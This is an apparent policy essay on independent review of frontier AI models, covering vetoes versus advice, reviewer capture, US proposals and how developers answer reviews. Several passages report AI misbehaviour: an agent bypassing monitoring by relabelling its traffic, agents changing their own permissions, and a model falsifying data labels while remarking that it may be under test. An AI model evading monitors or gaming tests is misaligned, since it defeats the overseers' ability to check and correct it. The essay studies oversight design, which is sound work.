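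Hatheway (2026), in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, criticised a reported plan for the US government to examine models without necessarily blocking any. She argued that review "without consequence does not equate with meaningful oversight". This criticism applies fairly to a review that stays confidential, but it is too strong as a general rule because a damning public report is a consequence.

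An ignored reviewer can do harm by making a decision the developer has already made look more credible. Suppose a developer announces a launch date and then gives a reviewer two weeks to examine the model. The reviewer reports serious doubts, but the developer launches anyway and writes in a blog post that independent experts examined the model before release. The statement is true, but it leaves readers worse informed than if there had been no review. The parties could agree that the developer may mention the review only alongside the reviewer's conclusion. This would stop the developer from misleading people, but it wouldn't prevent the release.

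Competition makes advice harder to follow, because a developer that holds back a model on a reviewer's advice loses customers to rivals that had more lenient reviewers or none at all. A legal veto avoids this problem by binding every developer. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) quotes a passage from Amodei's November essay that makes this argument for regulation. Amodei writes that even if most companies operate safely, a single company that does not can endanger the public.

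A veto also makes a finding of missing evidence harder to ignore. Kalkar and colleagues want "insufficient evidence" to count as a valid result of an evaluation, so that a developer cannot improve its result by withholding information. An adviser can report that result too, but a developer in a hurry may find it easier to accept than a clear failure. If the reviewer can block the launch, the developer has a strong reason to find the missing records.

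Supporters of a veto can answer some of the arguments for advisory review. The law can keep the developer responsible by refusing to treat a passed review as a defence. Amodei takes this position in a passage quoted in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), where he writes that simply complying with AI legislation should not protect companies from liability. To preserve candour, one body can write the review and another can decide what to do about it. Supporters have no comparable answer to the objections about mistakes and capture, whose strength depends on how common those problems are.

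A true veto requires a law, because a contract can't create one. Schuett and colleagues point out that a company that defies a contractually binding board faces, at worst, liability for breach of contract. For example, a company could pay a $50 million penalty and go ahead with a launch worth $500 million.

### How much capture a veto can survive

A simple model, with invented numbers, shows how far capture can go before a veto does worse than advice. Take an AI system that really is dangerous. The reviewer detects the danger with probability *d*. The developer has captured the reviewer with probability *c*, and a captured reviewer never objects. Call this probability *c_A* for an adviser and *c_B* for a reviewer with a veto. The developer acts on advice with probability *a*, while a veto always works. The chance of preventing the harm is then:

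- with advice, *d* × *a* × (1 − *c_A*)
- with a veto, *d* × (1 − *c_B*)

Suppose the reviewer detects half of all real dangers.

| Type of review | Chance that the developer acts on an objection | Chance of capture | Chance of preventing the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.18 |
| Veto, some capture | 1 | 0.3 | 0.35 |
| Veto, heavy capture | 1 | 0.7 | 0.15 |
| Advice with publicity | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.36 |

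The reviewer's skill, *d*, cancels out of the comparison. The veto prevents more harm than advice when 1 − *c_B* is greater than *a* × (1 − *c_A*). With the numbers in the first row, the right-hand side is 0.4 × 0.9, or 0.36, so the veto prevents more harm as long as *c_B* is below 0.64, which is more than six times the adviser's 0.1 chance of being captured.

If public pressure makes the developer act on advice 80 percent of the time, the threshold falls to 0.28, so advice works better than a veto even if the developer captures the veto holder only 30 percent of the time. The case for a veto therefore depends heavily on how often developers would ignore advice.

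This probably overstates the benefit of publicity a little, because an adviser whom developers usually follow is also more worth capturing. If the adviser's chance of capture rose to 0.3 as well, the threshold would go back up to 0.44. The model may also overstate the benefit of a veto, since it assumes that a reviewer with a veto finds as much as an adviser does. If employees' wariness cut that reviewer's detection rate from 0.5 to 0.25, a veto with a 30 percent chance of capture would prevent the harm only 17.5 percent of the time, slightly less than ordinary advice.

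### The price of blocking safe models

The model so far covers only dangerous systems, so a veto can never do damage in it. Now suppose that developers submit 100 systems, five of them dangerous, and that an uncaptured reviewer wrongly objects to one safe system in ten. The chance of capture is still 0.1 for the adviser and 0.3 for the veto holder, and developers act on 40 percent of advice, right or wrong.

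On average, advice stops 0.9 dangerous systems and 3.4 safe ones, while the veto stops 1.75 dangerous systems and 6.65 safe ones. The veto blocks about 3.8 extra safe systems for each extra dangerous one it stops, so it is worth having if missing a dangerous system does more than 3.8 times as much harm as wrongly blocking a safe one.

That test is easy to pass if the danger is a biological weapon and the wrongful block lasts a month, but much harder if the danger is a chatbot that gives poor tax advice. It also gets harder as real dangers become rarer. If only one system in 1,000 were dangerous, the veto would block about 200 extra safe systems for each extra dangerous one it stopped. This is a good reason to limit a veto to catastrophic risks and to require a low false-alarm rate from whoever holds it.

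The model leaves out a lot. Developers can probably recognise some mistaken advice and ignore it, which would make advice look better. If they expected a veto, some would build safer systems to avoid being blocked, and others would hide evidence. It also leaves out the possibility that a rival company or a politician has captured the reviewer, who might then block too much. And it treats all safe systems alike, although blocking one that helps hospitals defend themselves against hackers would do more harm than blocking a video generator.

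### When a board can block a safety finding

The reasoning changes when a board decides whether a safety finding may be published, because the developer now wants the board to say no.

Suppose a board has five members, any one of whom can block publication of a finding, and each has an independent 10 percent chance of having been captured by the developer. The chance that the developer has captured none of them is 0.9^5, or about 59 percent. That leaves a 41 percent chance that it has captured at least one, which is enough to suppress the finding.

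If the same five people could each block a *release*, the developer would have to capture all of them to get its release approved, and the chance of that is one in 100,000. Giving every member a veto protects well against a developer that wants approval, but very badly against one that wants to stop publication, because it needs to capture only one member. A publication board that needed three votes to block would be much safer, because the chance that the developer had captured a majority would be just under 1 percent.

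These figures assume that the developer captures each member separately. If it picked all five from the same circle of friends, it may have captured all of them or none, and the chance would then be about 10 percent under any of these rules. A careful voting rule is therefore of little use if the developer appoints the board.

An advisory board avoids most of these problems because it can only attach its dissent to a finding. The finding is still published, with a note that, for example, two members thought the method unsound. A developer that captures a member can get a misleading paragraph added, but readers can compare that paragraph with the finding.

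The case against a purely advisory board is that some findings are dangerous to publish. In 2022 Fabio Urbina and colleagues reported that they had set an AI system for drug discovery to look for toxic molecules instead of avoiding them. In under six hours it proposed 40,000, including the nerve agent VX and others that it predicted would be more toxic. If a researcher had insisted on publishing the whole list, a board's dissent would not have helped, because the list could not be recalled once it was public.

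However, Urbina's group published the warning without the list, and most dangerous findings about AI can probably be divided this way. A board could have the power to withhold the harmful details by majority vote, for a fixed period and with written reasons, but no power over the conclusion. A developer will sometimes argue that attackers could learn where to look from the conclusion alone. That may be true for a few weeks, so the board might also delay a conclusion briefly, but only while the developer fixes the problem.

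Blocking publication for longer should require approval from someone outside the company. In 1979 the US government went to court to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how hydrogen bombs work. A judge temporarily blocked the article, and the government dropped the case six months later after similar information appeared elsewhere. The government had to persuade a judge in a publicly known case, whereas a company's publication board can block a finding without anyone outside knowing it exists.

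The board's rules should also specify what happens if it fails to decide. Schuett and colleagues note that a high quorum or a large required majority can bias a board towards inaction. If a publication board fails to decide, the finding should be published by default. Otherwise, the developer could suppress it by getting two members to miss the meeting.

### Delay, escalation and a regulator's decision

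Some arrangements between advice and a full veto can make a developer stop without letting the reviewer block it permanently. The simplest is a delay. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) considers three options for a company that a reviewer finds has broken its own safety framework. The company could carry on regardless, delay certain actions until it complies in key areas, or delay them until it complies in every area. Even the paper's most comprehensive package delays actions only until the company complies in key areas, because waiting for full compliance would be expensive and leave the company very little flexibility.

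One proposal is for the company to decide before the review which areas are key and which actions it would delay. Deciding this in advance is sensible, but the proposal would also let the company act only on the findings it agrees with, so it could avoid any delay by disputing the finding. It would be better for the reviewer's finding to start the delay automatically, and for the reviewer to retest before the company can end the delay early, since a company in a hurry may fix the problem badly.

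A short delay also reduces the incentive for capture. If a permanent block would cost a developer $1 billion and a 30-day delay would cost $50 million, the developer would gain only a twentieth as much from capturing a reviewer who can only impose the delay. A delay also gives the public time to read the review before the launch. Developers can tolerate fixed delays. According to Stanton, Anthropic already waits 14 days after training a model before letting it do research to improve future models, although the company set this rule for itself and could drop it.

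Escalation moves the decision from the executives in charge of the launch to the company's directors. Directors can replace those executives, but Schuett and colleagues observe that many work part-time and rely on management for information, so they need to hear from the reviewer directly. A contract could make the review binding unless the directors override it by the same majority that the reviewers reached. If four of five reviewers objected to a release, eight of ten directors would have to vote for it, and they could not later claim they were unaware of the objection.

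OpenAI already has the parts of such a system. It said in 2024 that its Safety and Security Committee, which will receive Transluce's complete findings, could delay a launch over safety concerns. The weakness of escalation is that directors, even if they are independent of the launch team, have a stake in the launch, since they usually want the company to prosper and often own shares in it.

In the third middle form, the reviewer supplies the evidence and a regulator decides. Kalkar and colleagues favour this for independent verification organisations (IVOs), whose findings they call "evidence, not verdicts". Drug approval works similarly. Companies pay for and run the trials, and the Food and Drug Administration decides whether the drug is safe enough to sell.

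Splitting the work like this does not by itself protect against capture. Suppose the developer has captured the reviewer with probability 0.1 and the regulator with probability 0.3. With the same detection rate as before, the chance of stopping a dangerous system is 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.7, or about 0.32. This is slightly lower than the 0.35 for a reviewer with a veto and a 30 percent chance of capture, because the developer can now get a dangerous system through by capturing either body.

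The split also means that a safe system gets blocked only if both the reviewer and the regulator get it wrong. If the reviewer publishes its findings, a captured regulator has to ignore them in public. And a regulator that can act on its own evidence does not depend on the reviewer. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation insists on this last point in *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*. It would let private assessors take on more of the work over time, but says "no arrangement of private assurers can ever substitute" for the government's authority to act.

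### Who could say no under current proposals

The main American proposals of 2026 do not give the reviewer a veto, and they differ over who else should have one. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* compares three proposals from June. The table adds Amodei's November plan and the Ban Superintelligence Act, a bill that Wilkins (2026) describes in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models*. The table is ordered from advice to the strongest veto.

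| Proposal | Who could stop a model | When |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's blueprint | Nobody; the government advises | Never |
| Draft Great American AI Act | A court | An IVO reports a breach or an imminent threat, and an attorney general asks for an order |
| Anthropic's framework | The government | An outside assessment finds that releasing the model poses an unacceptable risk |
| Amodei's November plan | The government | The model poses an unacceptable risk, even if the company only trains it or uses it internally |
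| Ban Superintelligence Act | A new federal department | The developer has no permit for advanced AI work |

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) candidly describes the dangers, along with early signs that AI is speeding up its own development. An advisory role for government fits poorly with that assessment. In an essay on 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI went further in one respect by calling for shared limits on how capable AI becomes. But Parekh (2026), in *AI*, points out that the essay names no role for government and no means of enforcement.

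The Great American AI Act's route through the courts gives developers the most protection against a mistaken or politically motivated block. Its advantage over a single regulator is that a state could still bring a case against a company with allies in the federal government, because the IVO would notify both the US attorney general and the attorneys general of any states that opt in. The drawback is that a judge who knows little about AI may have to decide within days.

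Anthropic's proposals would give the government the final decision. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei uses the FAA as a model and says the government should be able to block or reverse a release. He limits this power to four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could worsen the other three. Quartz (2026) reports that Anthropic's framework would cover only models trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations, from companies with over $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in AI research spending. These limits fit the earlier calculation, in which a veto makes most sense where missing a danger would be catastrophic.

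The wording of the trigger matters just as much. Kalkar and colleagues describe a draft bill that Anthropic floated to Congress, under which the government would act only on a finding of "imminent catastrophic risk". The risk would have to involve a biological weapon, a cyberattack or loss of control that could kill 50 or more people or cause $1 billion in damage. The word "imminent" makes this standard hard to meet, because a reviewer might be confident that a model could help someone build a weapon without being able to show that anyone was about to try.

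Amodei's November plan would let an agency intervene on weaker grounds and in more cases. Parekh calls it close to a "license to train" because the agency could stop a company from training a model that was too capable for its safeguards, even without an imminent risk. Reviewing training is also harder, because the reviewer would have to judge a model that does not fully exist yet.

The Ban Superintelligence Act would require a developer to get permission before starting, whereas the other proposals let it go ahead unless someone stops it. The head of the new department would also decide what counts as "advanced" AI and could change the definition. This would make the law hard to evade, but it would also give a lot of power to one political appointee.

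Such concentrated power may already exist without a statute. An executive order of June 2026, EO 14409, asks developers to voluntarily give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before selected partners get them. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) both sets the classified standard and decides which models meet it. This arrangement is not formally a veto, but ARI (2026) wrote in August that the Trump administration was "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria". If so, the choice is between a formal power to block and an informal one that nobody outside can check.

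Amodei proposes a "well-defined administrative process" to prevent "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls". The Federation of American Scientists wants federally funded research centres to assess the models and the agencies to keep the final decision. OpenAI would prefer to put the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a civilian body, in charge instead of the NSA, according to SiliconANGLE's *In policy paper, OpenAI diverges from White House on AI safety* (2026). A civilian agency could probably publish more of its reasons, though the NSA may know more about cyberattacks.

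Congress may well settle for less than a veto. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that the strictest state proposals failed to gain traction, while modest ones that mirror what companies already do became law. Any law that creates a power to block will have to specify what happens if the agency misses its deadline. If the developer may then proceed, an understaffed agency will let nearly everything through, and a developer could avoid a decision by overwhelming the agency with documents. If the developer has to wait, a long delay amounts to a ban. For catastrophic risks, waiting is the better default, as long as the developer can ask a court to order the agency to decide.

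## Making the developer answer the review

A reviewer without a veto influences a developer only if the developer acts on the advice. Outsiders often can't tell whether it has, because developers rarely have to explain in public what they changed and what they refused to change.

### How developers respond now

The most thorough count so far is the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, which Stephen Casper and three co-authors published in November 2026. It covers 449 reports on frontier AI systems that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026. It draws 1,120 distinct findings from these reports and classifies 211 of them as adverse results about an identifiable model or developer that might count as a credible safety hazard by the standards of developers' own safety frameworks.

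The researchers then looked for company responses to the 179 findings that met their criteria for significant risk. They counted a response only if the company publicly documented a specific, proportionate mitigation, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, and explicitly attributed it to the finding. They found no such response for 154 of the findings (86 percent). Policymakers took up 40 of the 211 adverse findings in some documented way, but only one case involved binding action.

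Developers may have acted on some of the other 86 percent of findings, since a developer can fix a problem without announcing it or crediting anyone. For example, *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic took less than 24 hours to fix a bug METR had found that left some of its AI agents unmonitored. Under the Belfer definition, that fix would count only if Anthropic had published and attributed it. If developers had quietly dealt with half of those 154 findings, the share with a proper response would be 57 percent instead of 14, but the public record would look the same.

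The record can also make developers' safety work look more effective than it is, because a mitigation that a company announces may not work. *Unmitigated?* (2026), a study of how the world's largest companies handle AI risks, says that its reliance on public documents probably led it to underestimate what companies do. But it also warns that a company that acknowledges a risk has not necessarily done anything effective about it.

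Some of the uncertainty comes from how the study counted responses. An evaluator may report a danger without recommending anything, so a developer's silence is not always a refusal. One fix may answer several findings, and developers had less than four months to respond to the newest findings before the study came out. Deciding whether a response was "proportionate" also required judgment, and Casper is a co-author of *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, which urges developers to publish their responses. The study is most convincing in showing that, for about six in seven significant findings, outsiders can't find a specific public account of what the developer did. Developers could fix that with little effort by writing one.

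### Getting the report to the right people in time

The developer needs the report early enough to change its mind before making the decision. Before releasing gpt-oss, a family of models that anyone can download and modify, OpenAI tested how dangerous a malicious user could make them. Outside assessors spent several weeks reviewing its methods and results, and OpenAI changed the final process in response to their comments.

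A developer that wanted only the appearance of a review could announce a Monday launch and accept the report the Friday before. To let readers check for this, the developer should publish the dates on which it received the report, decided to launch and launched. If the reviewer found serious problems but the developer changed nothing about the model, the safeguards or the schedule, the review probably came too late to affect the decision.

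Internal use is harder to cover because it has no launch day. A developer could let a few more teams use a model each week without ever calling it a decision. The agreement should therefore name the steps that need a review first, such as giving AI agents access to the code that trains new models.

The report also has to reach people who can overrule the team responsible for the problem. Charnock and colleagues propose making one senior employee formally accountable for the response and sending serious or unresolved concerns to the board or another oversight body. They point out that METR's public report on its March 2026 pilot at Anthropic describes no such formal route. METR may not have needed one for a bug that Anthropic readily fixed in a day, but it might have if the fix had meant delaying a product.

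Executives can satisfy a rule on board access by showing the directors a short, favorable summary, or by sending them 200 pages the night before a meeting. The New York Stock Exchange requires the audit committees of listed companies to meet their auditors separately from management. An AI reviewer could ask to meet the directors without executives present, then state publicly whether that meeting took place and how many days the directors had the full report. Homewood and colleagues suggest letting employees read a lightly redacted version of the report under a non-disclosure agreement. An executive who misdescribed the report would then risk being contradicted by much of the staff.

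Directors or trustees who receive a warning must also be able to show what they did about it. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which exists to hold the company to its mission, has appointed a majority of the board. But its governing agreement is not public, and *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board* (Yoshino and Lemos, 2026) describes the trust as working in "near-total opacity". If a reviewer took a concern to the trust, outsiders might never learn how it responded.

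### Answering each recommendation

American transport law offers a good template for the written response. When the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) sends a recommendation to the transportation secretary, the secretary has 90 days to say in writing whether the department will adopt all, part or none of it. The response is public and must include a timetable for whatever the department adopts and detailed reasons for whatever it refuses.

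Charnock and colleagues want AI developers to publish something similar, including who is responsible for each change. Ninety days is too long for them, since they may have released another model by then. Thirty days would be more useful, and if the review concerns a launch, the developer should answer before launching.

The easiest way for a developer to fake a response is to publish a blog post that thanks the reviewers and describes its safety work in general terms. A developer can also reword a recommendation and accept the easier version, turning "monitor every agent" into "continue to strengthen monitoring". The response should therefore quote each recommendation word for word and keep the reviewer's numbering, so that readers can spot any that are missing or changed.

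OpenAI set a useful precedent in its published material on gpt-oss by saying which of the assessors' recommendations it had adopted and why it had not adopted the others. Those recommendations concerned its testing methods, though, and a developer will probably find it harder to be candid about refusing to delay a launch.

A real reason for rejecting a recommendation gives readers something to check, such as a cost, a test result or another safeguard that does the same job. "Not feasible at this time" does not, because a developer could say it about any recommendation. A developer that accepts only part of a recommendation also needs to explain why it left out the rest. If the reason is confidential, the developer can give it to the reviewer, who can tell the public whether it was specific and whether it was convincing.

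### Checking the promised changes

A company's promise to fix a problem is only useful if the fix works. Kalkar and colleagues would have the company document and justify what it did. The reviewer would then retest the system and check that the correction had not broken anything related.

The retest needs to go beyond the example in the original report. In its pilot at Anthropic, METR found that changing a single setting relabelled an agent's traffic and let it bypass monitoring entirely. A developer could lock that one setting and pass an exact repeat of the test. But the monitoring would still rely on labels, and an agent might find another way to change them. A reviewer who tries several variations would catch this remaining weakness.

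A developer can also promise a change and quietly never make it. The change may stay "in progress" for a year, or the reviewer's contract may end before the deadline. Charnock and colleagues point out that a reviewer who isn't there continuously may not learn until the next review that a developer failed to act. They want reviewers to report publicly, at least every quarter, which recommendations are still outstanding. Where continuous review isn't possible, the original agreement should include a prepaid retest, so that the developer can't avoid it by declining to hire the reviewer again.

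### Three track records

Advisory bodies in other fields can point to high acceptance rates, but these are much harder to interpret than they look.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can ask a panel made up mostly of outside experts to vote on questions such as whether to approve a drug, but it does not have to follow the vote. *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making* (Daval, Teng and colleagues, 2023) compared 298 votes from 2010 to 2021 with what the agency then did. The FDA's action matched 262 of the votes, or 88 percent.

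One year after each panel vote on a new drug, the FDA had followed 85 percent of the favourable votes and 88 percent of the unfavourable ones. By November 2022 it had approved 142 of the 147 drugs that panels supported, but also 20 of the 60 that they opposed. Many of the later approvals came years after the vote, when new evidence may have emerged. How closely the FDA appears to follow its panels therefore depends on when the count stops. The FDA seldom asked a panel to vote again before approving a drug the panel had opposed, so nobody knows how many of the advisers would have changed their minds.

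The FDA's agreement with its advisers is also weak evidence of their influence. Daval and colleagues suggest that the advisers may persuade the FDA, that they may predict what it was going to do anyway, or that the FDA may organise the panel to favour the decision it wants. The last possibility arose in July 2026, when a panel narrowly supported broader use of four peptides (short chains of amino acids) despite little evidence that they were safe or effective. Fidler (2026) reported in *FDA panel endorses broader use of certain peptides* that the vote was a victory for the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr. According to RAPS's *This Week at FDA*, FDA staff had raised concerns internally about conflicts of interest before the meeting. If the FDA follows the vote, its agreement rate will rise.

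The FDA also chooses when to ask for advice. It held 50 panel meetings in 2012 and only 18 in 2021. *Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence*, a review of earlier research, interprets the FDA's choices as strategic, saying the agency uses panels to gain legitimacy and avoids reconvening them before a controversial reversal. Cost and the pandemic could also explain the drop in meetings. An AI developer that decides which models to send for review could raise its own acceptance rate by holding back the difficult ones.

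The NTSB judges for itself whether the recipient of a recommendation has done enough. In 2025 it closed 67 recommendations as acceptable and nine as unacceptable, according to NTSB's *Safety Recommendations*. That acceptance rate is also 88 percent, but unlike the FDA's figure, it excludes recommendations that are still open. A recipient that does nothing therefore doesn't lower the rate until the NTSB closes the recommendation as unacceptable. NTSB's *Safety Recommendation Acceptance Rates by Year* (2009) gives older figures that stay between 80.5 and 82.5 percent for 21 years. That is suspiciously steady for separate annual rates, so they may be running totals, which would hide a bad year.

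An overall rate can also hide the recipients with the worst records. InvestigateTV's *Up in the Air* found that the NTSB had closed nearly a quarter of its recommendations to the Federal Aviation Administration over 25 years as unacceptable or replaced them after a later crash. The Federal Railroad Administration had acted on only five of 81 recommendations, according to the journalism centre's analysis covered in *Investigative report examines FRA inaction on safety recommendations* (2026).

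Even a public disaster doesn't guarantee a quick response. The NTSB made 50 recommendations after a helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington in January 2025, killing 67 people. Six months after the recommendations were issued, NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy said the country was "no closer today" to addressing many of the safety gaps, WTOP reported in *NTSB chair pleads for urgency from Congress* (2026).

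Meta's Oversight Board makes policy recommendations alongside its binding rulings on users' posts. Meta must respond publicly to both, but it may reject the recommendations. Yoshino and Lemos, both Board members, write that it has issued more than 200 decisions and more than 300 recommendations. By the Board's own count, Meta has adopted about 75 percent of the recommendations in whole or in part.

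Meta's compliance with the rulings shows little about how persuasive the Board is, because Meta agreed in advance to comply and restoring one post affects it very little. The 75 percent figure matters more, since a policy change can affect millions of posts. But "in whole or in part" could cover anything from a complete reform to one new sentence in a help page. The Board also has a reason to prefer a generous count, because a high rate makes it look effective.

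### Advice trimmed to fit

A reviewer can raise its acceptance rate by leaving out recommendations it expects the developer to refuse. Suppose a reviewer thinks a developer should make ten changes, and the developer is willing to make four. If the reviewer recommends all ten, its acceptance rate is 40 percent. If it leaves out five that the developer would refuse, the rate doubles to 80 percent, but the developer makes the same four changes and the public never learns about the five left out.

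A reviewer can sensibly drop some recommendations, because a developer may take a short list of important changes more seriously than a long one. To let readers judge these cuts, the reviewer could write its recommendations before discussing them with the developer, and later publish how many it dropped or weakened and why. It could describe a recommendation in general terms if publishing the details would be dangerous.

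The acceptance rate may also be high because the developer already planned to make the changes. To help check this, the developer could give the reviewer a dated list of its planned safety changes before seeing the draft review. If three of its four accepted recommendations were already on the list, the review caused at most one new change, though it may have made the others happen sooner.

### A model response table

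In this invented example, a reviewer examined how a developer controls the AI agents it uses internally, and made five recommendations. Before seeing the developer's answers, the reviewer assigned a weight of 3 to each important recommendation and 1 to each minor one. The deadlines run from the day the developer received the report, and the table shows the position after 100 days.

| Recommendation (weight) | Answer | Developer's explanation | Deadline | Verified by the reviewer? |
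|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Monitor agents that other agents start (3) | Accepted | Monitoring now covers them | Day 30 | Yes; it caught 49 of 50 planted test actions |
| 2. Have a person check every serious alert within four hours (3) | Partly accepted | Within 24 hours, because the team has no night shift | Day 60 | Yes; staff had checked all 40 sampled alerts within 24 hours |
| 3. Update the staff guide to reporting incidents (1) | Accepted | New guide issued | Day 30 | Yes |
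| 4. Stop agents from changing their own permissions (3) | Accepted | Engineers are working on a fix | Day 90 | No; an agent still could in the retest |
| 5. Keep the next model from more teams until 1 and 4 pass a retest (3) | Rejected | "Our existing process is sufficient" | None | Nothing to verify |

The developer could truthfully announce that it had accepted 80 percent of the recommendations (four of five) in whole or in part. To score the response, a reader can give full credit for an accepted change that the reviewer has verified, half credit for a verified partial change, and nothing for a promise that has missed its deadline. The developer then gets 3 + 1.5 + 1 + 0 + 0 = 5.5 points out of 13, or 42 percent. The reader should leave out any change that is not yet due.

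The half credit for the second recommendation is debatable. A night shift does cost money, and the developer was open about that, but an agent can do a lot of damage in 20 extra hours. Giving no credit for it would lower the score to 31 percent.

A developer shouldn't lose points for rejecting bad advice. If the developer had shown that the older model was easier for agents to misuse, and that a delay would therefore increase the danger, a reader might reasonably drop the fifth recommendation from the calculation, making the score 5.5 out of 10, or 55 percent. The reply "Our existing process is sufficient" doesn't justify dropping a recommendation, especially as that process had let agents change their own permissions.

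The reader should also consider the answers together. The developer missed its deadline for the fourth recommendation and rejected the fifth, which was to keep the new model from more teams until the fourth had been carried out. If it has since given those teams the model, more people are now using a more capable system whose agents can still change their own permissions. That matters more than the difference between 42 and 55 percent, and the reviewer should tell the board before the next quarterly report.

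## Publishing how the review was done

Readers can't judge a developer's response to a review unless they know how good the review was. If a reviewer reports no sign of sabotage, readers can't tell from that conclusion alone whether the reviewer searched for three months or an afternoon, or used every record or only the ones the developer picked out.

In its statement of 16 November 2026 on the OpenAI pilot, Apollo Research said that OpenAI had agreed to let it publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. Apollo called this agreement "essential" and called the rights it grants "meta-transparency" rights.

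### What Apollo may tell the public

Apollo will publish two reports, according to the terms Mowshowitz quotes. One will cover whether training rewards models for subverting their developers. The other will cover safety tests, internal use, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind subversion. Each report will include the questions Apollo could not assess.

Meta-transparency, which means disclosing how a review was done, is separate from the right to publish findings. If Apollo reported that a model had hidden its plans from OpenAI's monitors, it would be publishing a finding, whereas reporting that OpenAI had shown it only one stage of training would be meta-transparency.

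A reviewer can have the right to publish its results without the right to disclose how the review was done, or the reverse. Under the contract excerpts that OpenAI published in 2025, a tester could have published an approved result without being free to say that it had needed approval. Transluce can't publish its results on OpenAI's internal-only models, but it can say whether OpenAI's restrictions affected its conclusions.

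Apollo had a particular reason to insist on meta-transparency. EconoTimes reports that Apollo had already said the pilot's terms did not meet its standards for a credible embedded evaluation. Apollo also refuses work that would misrepresent its research, a policy it described in *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025). It could take part in the pilot without breaking that policy only if it was free to say how the terms fell short. Otherwise OpenAI could have announced that Apollo was examining its models, while Apollo had to keep quiet about what it was not allowed to examine.

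Apollo complained publicly about the narrowed assignment while OpenAI still had time to widen access. But OpenAI disputes the complaint, and an outsider can't tell who is right without reading what they signed.

### When the evidence has to stay secret

An expert can often work out how thorough a review was from the evidence in the report. If the developer has removed that evidence, readers have only the verdict and whatever the reviewer is allowed to say about the process.

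METR's November assessment of Anthropic shows how useful it can be to publish how a review was done. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, but would not have been surprised if the factor were 1.3 or 3. Anthropic redacted most of the best evidence, but METR had the right to say so, and to say whether any findings depended heavily on it. METR also published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss.

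Readers therefore know that the estimate rests on more than the evidence in the report. METR also told them that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, which is a good reason to treat the estimate as tentative. Readers would not have had that reason if METR had been free to publish only its conclusion.

Even describing a redaction can reveal sensitive information, as METR found with some of Anthropic's redactions. Reviewers could address this by giving different audiences different amounts of detail. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's industry department (ISED), distinguishes between the public, trusted bodies such as governments, and the developer. A reviewer could tell the public that it had left two redactions undescribed, and describe them fully to a government institute that could say whether they mattered.

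### What to publish, and why

A reviewer can put most of this in a one-page *process statement* at the front of the report. It should begin with who chose the reviewer and whether the developer approached anyone else, because readers can't otherwise tell if the developer shopped for a lenient reviewer. It also has to name the reviewer. When the Future of Life Institute compared developers in late 2025, OpenAI had named nine outside testers of its GPT-5 model, while Google DeepMind and xAI had used outside testers without naming them. One of OpenAI's nine was Microsoft's AI Red Team. Microsoft owns a large stake in OpenAI, and readers can discount the result for that reason only if they see the name rather than a mention of "external experts".

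Readers need to know how much a reviewer is paid, by whom and when, because a reviewer still owed half the fee has a reason to please whoever owes it. Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy* shows why a general assurance is not enough. Transluce received no revenue directly from AI developers in 2025, and by November 2026 it had carried out no paid evaluations. But the policy also discloses that 32 percent of Transluce's 2025 revenue came from the personal holdings of Anthropic employees and 6 percent from those of OpenAI employees, all as unrestricted donations. A statement that Transluce takes no money from developers would have been true, but it would have left out the source of more than a third of its income.

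The statement should describe each personal tie and what the reviewer did about it. "We managed conflicts under our policy" could mean that a former employee of the company stayed out of the review or that she wrote the verdict.

Publishing the dates and hours of access lets readers judge how much work a result rests on. Apollo Research had three days to test a near-final version of OpenAI's Astra model. Astra falsified data labels in 0.17 percent of runs, compared with 36 percent for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. In 41 to 51 percent of samples, Astra's output also included remarks that it might be in a test. Because of these remarks and the short testing time, Apollo concluded that the low rates were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way. METR's team at Anthropic, by contrast, did the equivalent of about two and a half people's full-time work for just over 11 weeks,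 or roughly 1,100 hours.

Readers also need to know which systems the reviewer examined, including versions and settings. A model may refuse a request with its safety filters on but answer it with them off. A reviewer who tested only the filtered version has learned little about what happens when someone gets past the filters.

A list of the requests the developer refused lets readers distinguish a review that found no problems from one that was unable to look for them. The list should include requests the developer answered too late to be useful.

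The statement should also give the number of redactions, the reason for each, and their effect on the conclusions. It should count the reviewer's removals separately from the developer's. For example, the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio withholds material that could help someone do harm, so readers of its reports would want to know whether SecureBio or the developer removed any missing material.

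Changes between the draft and the final report matter because an edit can mislead without removing any facts. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) gives an example from two versions of Anthropic's own August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two, and it called a factor above two plausible. The public sentence was defensible, since Anthropic thought the central estimate was more likely too high than too low, but it gave readers the impression of a wider margin. If a developer persuades a reviewer to make a change like this, readers should see both wordings.

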